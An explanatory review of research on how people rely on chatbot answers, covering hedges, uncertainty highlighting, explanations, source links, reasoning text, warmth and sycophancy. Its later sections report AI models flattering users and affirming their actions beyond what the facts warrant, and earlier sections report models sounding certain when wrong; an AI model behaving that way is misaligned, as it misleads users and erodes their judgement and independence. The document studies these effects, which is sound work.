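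The extra words did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, and the data favoured no real difference. Steyvers and colleagues infer that people read the explanations superficially and treated length as a sign of quality. So a chatbot that follows "I am not sure" with several sentences of argument may weaken the warning.

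### The same hedge in another language

The information a hedge gives also depends on how often speakers of the language hedge. Linguists have found that Japanese speakers routinely use phrases such as "I think" and "maybe", while German and Mandarin speakers use more emphatic ones. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, put 7,494 exam questions to GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Models rarely indicate their certainty unless asked, so the prompts included sample answers with phrases expressing certainty and uncertainty.

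GPT-4o broadly followed each language's habits. In Japanese, 59% of its answers had weak phrases. Strong phrases, which express near-total certainty, appeared in 80% of its Mandarin answers and 42% of its English ones. But 11% of its strongly worded answers were wrong in English, 15–16% in French, German and Japanese, and 18% in Mandarin. Part of the difference arises because GPT-4o made more mistakes overall in the languages other than English.

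GPT-4o's strongly worded English answers were somewhat more likely to be correct than its English answers overall, about 19% of which were wrong. The smallest Llama model's strongly worded answers were barely more accurate than its others, with errors in 38% of its strongly worded English answers and 41% of all its English answers.

The researchers then recruited 45 bilingual people for each pairing of English with French, German or Japanese. Participants saw hard geography questions, such as what the capital of Kiribati is, and only the opening words of an AI's reply to each. They chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves.

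| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly worded GPT-4o answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Strongly worded replies that people relied on | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| Estimated risk of relying on a wrong one | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

People relied on Japanese replies more than on English replies of similar strength, including replies with a hedge. The same people answered in both languages, so the difference can't come from Japanese speakers being more trusting. They apparently took Japanese hedges as ordinary politeness and gave them less weight. A developer who tested hedges only in English would overestimate how much they reduce reliance in Japanese, even though the model hedges more often in Japanese.

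The last row of the table is a projection, calculated by multiplying the two rows above it. The error rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography questions, and nobody observed people following these wrong answers.

### Colours and confidence labels

Colour can show which part of an answer is doubtful, which a hedge at the start doesn't do. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which people chose between pairs of cars for a delivery business. The better car had more cargo space for its length.

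In the first experiment, which had no highlighting, 90 people used either a search tool running GPT-3.5 or an ordinary search engine. The two groups did about equally well on four easy car comparisons. The fifth included a Toyota 4Runner, and GPT-3.5 tended to give its cargo space with the seats up instead of folded down. On that comparison, 47% of people with the AI tool chose the right car, compared with 93% of those with the search engine. Yet the two groups rated their tools as equally reliable.

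In the second experiment, all 120 people used an AI tool, this time running GPT-3. Some saw its answers without colours. Others saw a measurement marked red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less, and a third group also saw the remaining measurements marked green. On the hard comparison, 26% chose correctly without colours, 53% with red alone and 58% with both. Most people who saw colours asked more than one question before deciding, whereas most people without colours asked only one.

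In this study, the highlighting reduced overreliance with no sign of more underreliance, since accuracy on the easy comparisons stayed about the same. But the conditions were ideal, because the researchers had given the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the hard comparison. Red marks therefore fell mostly on wrong numbers, and people who asked again usually got the right ones. Participants had few chances to wrongly reject a correct number that was marked red.

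In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave about 400 people advice from GPT-4o, half of it good and half bad. For some of them, they highlighted GPT-4o's less probable words in pink or red. On logic questions from a law-school entrance test, when a person's first answer differed from the advice, highlighting reduced the share of wrong advice that people followed from 56% to 38%. It also reduced the share of right advice they followed, from 66% to 52%. The second drop was not statistically significant, but it is too large to dismiss.

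In another task, people estimated how many objects were in a picture. Highlighting significantly reduced how often they adopted good advice in full, from 47% to 30%. So in this experiment the highlighting reduced overreliance but increased underreliance, and it did not significantly improve people's accuracy in either task.

A fixed note under every answer, reminding people to verify the advice, did better on the logic questions. People who saw it followed 44% of the wrong advice and 71% of the right advice, a significant improvement in the ratio between the two. It didn't produce a similar improvement in the estimation task. Because the note never changed, people couldn't use it to identify bad advice, but perhaps it prompted them to think again. Bo and colleagues caution that users may learn to ignore a warning they see every time.

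Highlighting uncertainty in an AI's answer can even increase agreement with it. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. When the interface shaded individual words according to their probability, agreement with the AI rose from 67.4% to 73.0%. It rose for both right and wrong answers, possibly because people took the unshaded words as confirmed.

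Another group saw a diagram with a separate uncertainty score for each step of the argument. They agreed with the AI about as often as people who saw no scores, but they searched the web less and clicked on the AI's links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for people who saw no scores. They may have treated the diagram as a substitute for checking. A third group saw one score for the whole answer. None of the three displays improved accuracy.

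One problem is that a word's probability isn't the probability that it is true. A model may give "large" a low probability merely because "big" would fit equally well. In the car experiment, the highlighting covered only measurements, where an improbable number is more likely to be wrong. Spatharioti and colleagues cite a similar finding by Vasconcelos and colleagues that programmers got more help from highlighting that marked the code they would probably need to edit than from highlighting based on the model's own probabilities.

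The largest experiment on such signals measured what people thought of an answer, not whether they relied on it. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers were plainly wrong, such as advice to water a snake plant every day. Answers came with confidence labels, percentages, source icons or no signal, and the researchers assigned high and low confidence to both right and wrong answers.

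On average, people rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 out of 5, and those marked as low confidence at 3.62. The effect was similar for right and wrong answers, so a high-confidence label made wrong answers slightly more believable and a low-confidence label made right answers slightly less believable. Participants had no decision to make, so the experiment can't show whether any of the signals reduced overreliance or raised underreliance.

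Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people, who disagreed about what a confidence score means. Some took 85% as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate. Even an accurate score would mislead one interviewee, who thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she didn't need to.

### Why models tend to sound certain

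Rathi and colleagues report that people rely even more on plain statements, such as "The answer is", than on emphatic ones. Leaving out hedges is therefore enough to make a chatbot seem sure of everything it says.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest that preference training is one cause. Developers ask people to compare possible answers and train the model to produce the kind people prefer. If people prefer detailed and assured answers, the model will learn to give them, even when its internal confidence is low. Some of the experiments indirectly support this idea. First-person hedges made people less willing to use the medical search tool, and in the experiment by Bo and colleagues, highlighting lowered ratings of the advice's accuracy and helpfulness. Training a model on such ratings could remove hedges that help users make better decisions.

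The order in which models write may also contribute. Once a model has stated an answer, the most probable continuation is text that supports it, even if another answer was nearly as probable. Steyvers and colleagues compare this to the way people think more highly of an option after choosing it. Rathi and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that models learn from online forums where people ask questions confidently and answer them with hedges, which could lead a model to associate hedges with good answers. Neither team tested these explanations.

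Asking the chatbot how sure it is may not help much. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which models reported an average confidence of 94% in their explanations, regardless of how good the explanations were. It also describes a later finding by Jackson and colleagues that models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious. If so, two people who phrased the same question differently could get different amounts of information about the risk.

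### When the model's confidence is wrong

Even a chatbot that expressed its internal confidence exactly would miss some errors. In the earlier example with 100 answers, the model had 50% confidence in half of them. If it hedged all of those, it would flag 24 of its 30 errors, along with 26 right answers. About 48% of the hedged answers would be wrong, which is above the thresholds of 26% and 43% estimated from the medical experiment, so hedging would probably help. But the other six errors would be in answers the model had 90% confidence in, and they would reach the user without a warning.

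If the model's confidence had nothing to do with its accuracy, about 15 of 50 hedged answers (30%) would be wrong. A first-person hedge would then barely be worth having, and an impersonal one would do more harm than good. A more accurate model makes fewer mistakes, so it must be better at recognizing its mistakes for its hedges to be useful. The experiments here used older models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and don't show how well newer models recognize their mistakes.

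It is less clear whether hedging some answers makes people trust the rest too much. Warren and colleagues' results suggest that an explicit sign of high confidence makes a wrong answer slightly more believable. In the car experiment, the red and green highlighting would have shown a wrong number in green if the model had given it a high probability. Leaving out the hedge may be safer than adding such a sign. In the medical experiment, people who saw impersonal hedges on other answers followed 67.2% of the unhedged wrong answers, almost exactly the same share as people who saw no hedges.

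## Do explanations and sources help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

A reader who sees "I'm not sure" learns that the answer may be wrong, but nothing about the question itself. An explanation or a link to a source could give her something to check. Most chatbots explain their answers without being asked, and some add links. Explanations and links help people only if they use them to test the answer. People who take them as a sign that the chatbot knows the subject could find wrong answers more convincing as well as right ones.

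### What people look for in an answer

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people answer three questions each with ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, to find out which features of an answer people notice. Participants thought aloud as they worked. They could ask follow-up questions and open any sources ChatGPT gave, but they couldn't search the web themselves. They ended up agreeing with ChatGPT's first answer in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and in 9 of the 13 where it was wrong.

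Participants said they judged ChatGPT's answers by their explanations, their sources, and whether ChatGPT contradicted itself. One said a fuller explanation made it easier to rely on the answer. Another lost trust after ChatGPT gave inconsistent answers to simple questions. Sometimes ChatGPT contradicted itself within a single answer, for example by claiming both that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo and that each city had hosted them twice.

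Participants then repeated the tasks with suggested prompts, such as requests for sources, a step-by-step explanation or reasons the answer might be wrong. Only three of 47 final answers changed, all from wrong to right. Confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. Over both rounds, participants answered correctly 11 times when ChatGPT was wrong, and in seven of those cases they had checked a source. One participant had to work out how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on every square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and the participant noticed only after looking at a source.

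### Explanations and sources have different effects

Kim and colleagues then ran a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight yes-or-no factual questions, chosen because fewer than half of a pilot group had answered them correctly. They had help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong on four of the questions. Theta's answers came alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both an explanation and links. The links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages.

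The first two rows of the table give the experiment's results. The last two are calculations of how often people would be right overall, given how accurate the AI is. The 95% row assumes people would treat a more accurate AI's answers the same way.

| | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers followed | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
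| People's accuracy, AI right 50% | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| People's accuracy, AI right 95% | 65% | 75% | 71% | 77% |

When people saw only the answer, they followed wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions on which most people's first guess is wrong. Adding an explanation made people follow right answers 11.0 points more often and wrong ones 4.6 points more often. These increases were not significantly different, so there is no clear sign that explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Links to sources did help, making people follow right answers 6.2 points more often and wrong ones 10.0 points less often. The difference between those two effects was significant.

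Sources alone therefore gave the best results in the experiment, but they wouldn't for most chatbots. At these rates, adding an explanation to the sources makes people more accurate if the AI is right more than about 57% of the time. This is because an explanation mainly makes people more willing to agree with the AI, which helps when the AI is usually right.

ChatGPT wrote the explanations, and three of the 12 for wrong answers contradicted themselves, which was not part of the experimental design. In one, ChatGPT wrote that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. People followed wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, 83.3% when it was consistent and about 73% when there was none. (These figures combine answers with and without links.) This comparison is weaker than the others because it rests on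 three questions, which people might have answered differently even without the contradictions. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted themselves, so the experiment can't show whether a contradiction would make people reject a right answer.

### Why an explanation makes a wrong answer more convincing

One reason is that a language model can argue fluently for a right or a wrong answer. Kim and colleagues produced the explanations by asking ChatGPT why the right answer was correct, and then why the wrong answer was correct, so the explanations for wrong answers were misleading by design. Without links, participants could not tell from the quality of the argument which answers to doubt. They rated how well Theta justified its answers at 5.52 out of 7 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong.

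Checking an explanation also takes more effort than reading it. A paragraph about the human body takes seconds to read, but to find a false figure in it, a reader has to know the true one or look it up. Many people don't seem to feel the need to check. When a wrong answer came with an explanation, 27.6% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 65.3% when it came without one.

People also treat an explanation as evidence of competence. In written comments, 28 participants said they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation. Many people in the think-aloud study believed that ChatGPT's explanation described how it had reached its answer. Three participants who knew a lot about language models rejected this, and one said that ChatGPT had merely learned to write text that looks like an explanation. Chatbots can justify an answer that they reached in some other way,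 so a sensible explanation doesn't prove that the method was sound.

People miss some kinds of error in an AI's explanation much more often than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people a picture, a short scenario and an AI's judgement of whether the behaviour in it was morally acceptable. Each person read one explanation, and the researchers had put errors into some of them. When asked directly whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, 69.0% of people said yes if the explanation contained a contradiction, 66.3% if it contained an invented detail and 39.4% if it was missing a step. But 15.5% also said yes when the explanation had no error, so some of the other yes answers were probably guesses. People flagged fewer errors when the explanation used confident wording.

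These rates probably overstate how often people would notice errors in ordinary use, where nobody asks them to look for them. Invented details were also unusually easy to catch in this study, because participants could compare the explanation with the picture and the scenario. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine usually has nothing to compare the answer with.

### When explanations reduce overreliance

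*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. Explanations made people less likely to follow wrong advice in harder mazes, but made little difference in easy ones. Overreliance also fell when the explanation was easier to understand or a correct answer paid more.

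Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of being right. They can solve the problem themselves, check the answer or just accept it. An explanation makes checking more attractive only if checking takes much less effort than solving the problem. In a large maze, checking whether a proposed route hits a wall is much faster than finding a route. But if an AI answers a question about a passage and explains its answer in a paragraph, checking the paragraph may take as long as reading the passage.

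This account fits the factual questions well. Theta's explanations gave people more claims to verify and usually no way to verify them, so they didn't make answers easier to check. The contradictory explanations were an exception, because people could find the error by comparing two statements on the same screen. Links also made checking easier, since people didn't have to search for a relevant page.

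Even when an answer is easy to check, people need a reason to check it. Shaw and Nave's problems were easy to check, but people rejected about twice as many wrong answers when they received payment and feedback. Higher pay also reduced overreliance in the mazes. So an explanation is most likely to reduce overreliance when the problem is hard, the explanation is easy to check without outside knowledge, and the person cares about getting the answer right. If any of these conditions is missing, the explanation may just make the answer more persuasive.

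### Do people open the sources?

In the experiment with Theta, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, and 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. When the chatbot's answer was wrong, people who opened a link still got the question right only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open any. People chose whether to click, so part of this gap may be due to more careful people clicking more.

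People check citations even less when they have no task to complete. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers had no citations, one or five. For some participants, the citations came from a web search on the answer. For others, the researchers picked them at random from earlier participants' questions, so they were usually irrelevant. Citations appeared as numbers, and people could see the web address by moving the mouse over a number. They did so for only 9.8% of the answers with citations.

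People trusted answers with citations more, and one citation raised trust about as much as five. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. This difference presumably came from the few people who checked the citations, since a bare number looks the same whatever it links to. When people had checked a random citation, they rated the answer 7.55 on average, about the same as answers with no citation (7.73). An irrelevant citation therefore seems to raise trust only when people don't check it.

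The effect of links on trust may be small. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 Americans answers from Google's AI search on topics such as gun control and vaccines. Links raised average trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. Replacing a link with a broken or irrelevant one made no detectable difference to trust. Li and Aral conclude that links create trust even when they are invalid, but they replaced only one link per answer, so the study did not test answers whose links were all invalid.

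Neither study measured whether people followed the answers, and higher trust doesn't necessarily mean more overreliance. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people followed a wrong answer less often when it included links, even though they rated its justification higher (3.90 out of 7, versus 2.81 without links) and were more confident in their own final answer (5.43 versus 4.92).

There is little evidence on how irrelevant sources affect reliance. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, by Sohn, Hong and Park, reports a pilot study with only six participants. After opening a source, participants adopted 58% of answers when the source matched the answer and 16% when it didn't. With so few participants, these figures are at best weak evidence. Rejecting an answer because its source is irrelevant can be a mistake, since chatbots sometimes attach a bad link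 to a correct answer.

### Does it help to see the model's reasoning?

Many newer models write a long intermediate text before they answer, and chatbots may show users this text or a summary of it. Researchers have found that the text doesn't always reflect what led to the answer, even though it looks like a record of how the model solved the problem. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether this text helps people spot mistakes. They gave 125 high-school graduates hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

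| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full reasoning text accepted more right answers and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning text makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of both, as Theta's explanations did. The most promising result was for people who saw arguments for and against, who accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But each group had only 25 people, and most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The only ones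 that stand out from chance, and only barely, are the increases of about 14 points in right answers accepted.

People's sense that they understood the reasoning was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. They accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the full text helpful and 35.6% when they didn't, but they judged only 55.8% of answers correctly when they found it helpful, compared with 66.7% when they didn't. They were most likely to say they understood how the AI had reached its answer after reading the one-sided argument, even though a different model had written that argument after the answer had been given.

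### One wrong answer in four forms

One question for Theta's users was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The true share is a little under half. Suppose a chatbot wrongly answers "yes" to 100 people, and they behave like the average participant in that experiment.

If the answer comes alone, about 78 people will follow it. Many of them would have said "yes" without any help, since most of the pilot group got this question wrong.

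Now suppose the chatbot adds that Brazil is by far the largest country on the continent and contains several of its biggest cities. Both statements are true, but neither shows that Brazil has two-thirds of the population. About 83 people will follow the answer, and they will feel more confident in it. The explanation is missing a step, which is the kind of flaw people found hardest to notice in the study of moral judgements. A reader would have to look up two population figures to check the claim.

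The explanation that Theta's users saw included those figures, giving Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. Dividing the first by the second gives 49.5%, so anyone who does the division can reject the answer without looking anything up. Some participants said in their comments that they had done this. But going by the average for contradictory explanations, about 70 of the 100 people will say "yes".

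If the chatbot gives links to population tables and no explanation, about 68 of 100 people will follow the answer. Only about 28 will open a link, and they will need to find and compare the two figures. If the links lead to pages about Brazilian football instead, the people who open them will learn nothing about the population but may become suspicious. The other 72 won't know anything is wrong, and the links may make them trust the answer slightly more.

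## Does a warm or flattering chatbot win more trust?

An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing because people take it as a sign of competence. A chatbot's way of talking might have the same effect without adding any argument. Researchers have studied conversational manner, warmth and agreement with the user, which are easy to confuse. Suppose a man asks whether he was wrong to leave a friend's wedding early. A conversational chatbot responds to the details of his story as a person in a conversation would. A warm one uses a friendly and caring tone. An agreeing one tells him that he did nothing wrong. A chatbot could agree with him coldly or kindly tell him to apologise, so warmth and agreement are separate. Sycophancy is agreement or flattery beyond what the facts warrant.

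### A conversational manner and false health claims

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar (2026) told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a list and got false information back, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective against cancer than chemotherapy. Liao and Sundar randomly varied how conversational the assistant was, then asked people how credible they found it.

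People trusted the false information about ginger more when it came from the more conversational assistant. Liao and Sundar explain this by the "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgements or detect emotions. They argue that a conversational manner makes people less likely to assume this about the assistant, and so less sceptical of it. This explanation is less certain than the effect, because an earlier conference abstract by Liao and Sundar attributed the higher trust to social presence, the sense that somebody is there.

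The experiment also tested ways to prompt people to check answers. Some people saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer, which some could choose to click and the rest had to. A final group had no such tool. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and that nearly half of those with a choice clicked it.

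People who chose to click may already have been more suspicious. That can't explain an effect of the compulsory button, because the researchers assigned it at random. But since the assistant gave everyone false information, the experiment can't show whether people would also have been better at telling true answers from false ones. It measured how credible people found the claims, not whether they would have acted on them.

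### Warmth and the idea of a companion

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of warmth because it varied warmth separately from agreement. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves as the writer of a Reddit post about a conflict in which other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that either took their side or didn't, in either a warm, informal tone or a neutral, machine-like one. Whether the reply took their side had a large effect on how far they felt in the right and how willing they were to make amends, but its tone had no detectable effect on either.

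Warmth could still affect whether people check an answer. In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) had 57 people search for health information with one of two chatbot personas. They report that persona design is a promising way to influence how often people use source pages, and that its effect on checking varied with people's health literacy. The personas differed in both warmth and formality, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of warmth. It is also only suggestive, because there were fewer than 30 people per persona on average. In a fact-checking experiment described in the next section, warmth affected overreliance only indirectly.

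If people trust a conversational chatbot more because they forget it is a machine, a reminder might make them more careful. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*. They showed three groups a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and a fourth group saw no video. The machine video explained how a model generates text, the tool video explained which tasks a model suits, and the companion video described a model as a possible social partner with intentions. The scripts were otherwise the same.

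In the first study, with 470 people, those who saw the companion video attributed more mental capacities, such as intentions or memory, to language models. The other two videos did not change those beliefs but did affect other attitudes, including trust in the models' output.

A second study, with 604 people, also had them answer factual questions with help from a language model. People who had seen the machine video were less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. This change in behavior is useful, since a contradiction is a good reason to doubt an answer. The companion video changed people's beliefs about the model's mind the most, but the machine video produced the clearest change in reliance. So believing that a model has a richer mental life and relying on its answers need not go together.

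### How often models take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues also compared 11 language models with people on how often they affirm what a user has done or plans to do. Their headline figure, that the models did so 49% more often, appears to be an average of three percentage-point differences, each from a different set of texts.

On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models affirmed the user's action about 87% of the time, compared with 39% for people. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. On 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a former supervisor's signature, the models affirmed the action 47% of the time.

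The human rate for the Reddit posts is 0% because the researchers selected only posts with a verdict against the writer. Those posts therefore can't show how often models blame someone whom people would excuse. For the other two sets, the rates leave out replies that neither clearly affirmed nor clearly rejected the action. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 replies to requests for advice counted. When the researchers counted the ambiguous replies in other ways, models still affirmed users far more often than people did.

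The models tested in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint included GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. The tests ran between March and August 2025, so the rates may not hold for the chatbots people use now.

### What agreement does to the user

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to measure how a chatbot's agreement affects people. Two used imagined conflicts. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

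The table shows how much higher or lower the average rating was with the agreeing AI. The middle column comes from the experiment that also varied tone.

| | Imagined conflict | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the AI's response | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
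| Trust in the AI's integrity | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

In the live chat, the 25% increase was about one point on a seven-point scale, from roughly 4.2 to 5.2. Willingness to repair the conflict fell by about half a point, from roughly 4.9 to 4.4, so on average people still leaned towards making amends. The chatbot's agreement changed people's view of their own conduct more than their trust in the chatbot.

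All of these are ratings, including the ones about future conduct. The closest thing to a measure of behaviour is a letter that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, who never received it. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of people apologised or admitted fault in the letter after the disagreeing reply, compared with 50% after the agreeing one.

The effect may occur because the agreeing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Users may not notice the omission, since participants often described the agreeing chatbot as objective, fair or honest.

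### Agreement compared with what?

The experiments by Cheng and colleagues compare agreement with disapproval. According to the preprint, the other version of the live chatbot had to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". This matched Reddit users' verdict on the imagined conflicts, but there was no such verdict on the disputes in the live chat, and the researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous ones. Some participants had probably behaved well, and a chatbot that told them otherwise was giving them bad advice. The one-point difference is therefore between people whose chatbot always excused them and people whose chatbot always blamed them. It doesn't measure how far flattery moves people from the view they would reach with a fair adviser.

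Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison. They had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with an objective version and with mildly and strongly sycophantic ones. On a five-point scale, average trust was 4.26 for the ordinary chatbot and 3.73 for the objective one. The ordinary chatbot did not differ significantly from either sycophantic version on trust, respect or satisfaction. Developers might therefore lose some user approval by making a chatbot more objective, and might gain none by making it even more flattering. People exchanged about the same number of messages with each version, despite rating the objective one lower.

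### Three weeks with an agreeing chatbot

People can still prefer an agreeing chatbot to a neutral one. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants that compared the two. The sycophantic chatbot actively supported the user's views. The neutral one presented several perspectives, and a second step removed any remaining praise or validation from its replies. Both ran on GPT-4o with the same instructions about tone, so they should have differed less in warmth than in how much they agreed with the user.

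In the first study, 228 people rated how much they would value different kinds of support with a personal problem. They wanted understanding and recognition much more from someone close to them than from an AI, but wanted practical advice about equally from both. In the second study, 391 people discussed a personal problem with one of the chatbots. Those who used the sycophantic one felt it gave them more understanding, recognition and certainty, but not significantly more information. The largest difference was in recognition, at 0.73 standard deviations. If we picked one person from each group at random, the one who used the sycophantic chatbot would report more recognition about 70% of the time.

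The sycophantic chatbot also affected what people expected from others. In the third study, 592 people named someone they would normally go to with their problem, then discussed it with a chatbot. After talking to the sycophantic one, they expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand them (0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 standard deviations).

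The fourth study tested whether such effects last. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no chatbot. People with a chatbot were to have 12 conversations over three weeks about questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Every week, people rated how inclined they were to take a personal problem to their chatbot and to close friends and family.

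People still leaned towards friends and family, but those who had the sycophantic chatbot did so by 0.37 points less on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations) than those who had the neutral one. A random person from the sycophantic group would be more inclined towards the AI than a random person from the neutral group about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

In the trial by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, users' preference for the sycophantic AI lasted for three weeks of regular use, but the trial does not show that it grew. The difference between the groups appeared early and then persisted, although the researchers' statement that users "became nearly as likely" to seek advice from the AI as from people close to them suggests a gradual change. The question people answered before the trial was about AI chatbots in general, not the one they were about to use, so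 it is not a proper baseline for measuring change.

After three weeks, people in the sycophantic group were also slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people than those in the neutral group, rating them 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. The researchers detected no difference in how much time the two groups reported spending with others.

In the fifth study, 500 people tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one as the chatbot they most wanted to continue with, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to mention objective advice.

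Another experiment, with 1,099 people, suggests that some harms are smaller when a sycophantic chatbot is compared with a neutral one. After one conversation about a conflict, people who used the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than people who used the neutral one, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. Cheng and colleagues asked different questions, so the two results don't contradict each other. But they suggest that part of the effect in the live chat came from the chatbot that blamed people.

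### When flattery lowers trust

In some experiments, people trusted a chatbot less when it agreed with them. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that was either complimentary or neutral in tone, and that either moved towards their opinion or kept to a balanced view. People found the neutral chatbot more authentic and trusted it more when it moved towards their opinion, but they trusted the complimentary one less when it did so.

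The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026) explains the result by saying that people become suspicious when a chatbot both compliments and agrees with them, but are less likely to notice it changing its opinion when it doesn't compliment them. If so, obvious flattery is less dangerous than agreement without compliments, which people may mistake for independent confirmation. However, each of the four groups had only about 56 people, and they discussed a single topic. The study also measured only the trust they reported, without requiring them to make any decisions based on the chatbot's advice.

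The larger experiment on tone by Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern for trust in the AI's integrity. Their estimates suggest that agreement raised this trust by about 0.6 points on a scale from 0 to 7 when the tone was machine-like, and hardly at all when it was friendly. In this experiment, warmth cancelled the gain from agreement without turning it into a loss. It had this effect only on trust in integrity, and agreeing replies still made people feel they were in the right.

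A flattering chatbot also won less trust in an early test with factual questions. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), 100 people answered three questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half could use ordinary ChatGPT, and half a customised version that agreed with whatever they believed. Everyone had to consult the chatbot on the first question but could skip it on the other two. In the ordinary ChatGPT group, 47 of 50 people used the chatbot and followed its answers on all three questions, compared with 29 of 50 in the flattering group. Reported trust rose among people using ordinary ChatGPT and fell among those using the flattering version.

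This is compatible with the finding that people like agreement in a personal conflict. Someone who asks when Napoleon died wants the chatbot to correct her if she is wrong, so one that just repeats her guess doesn't help. If she asks whether she treated a friend badly, there is no answer to look up, and she may mistake agreement for a considered opinion. The customised chatbot also exaggerated its agreement, which made the flattery easy to notice.

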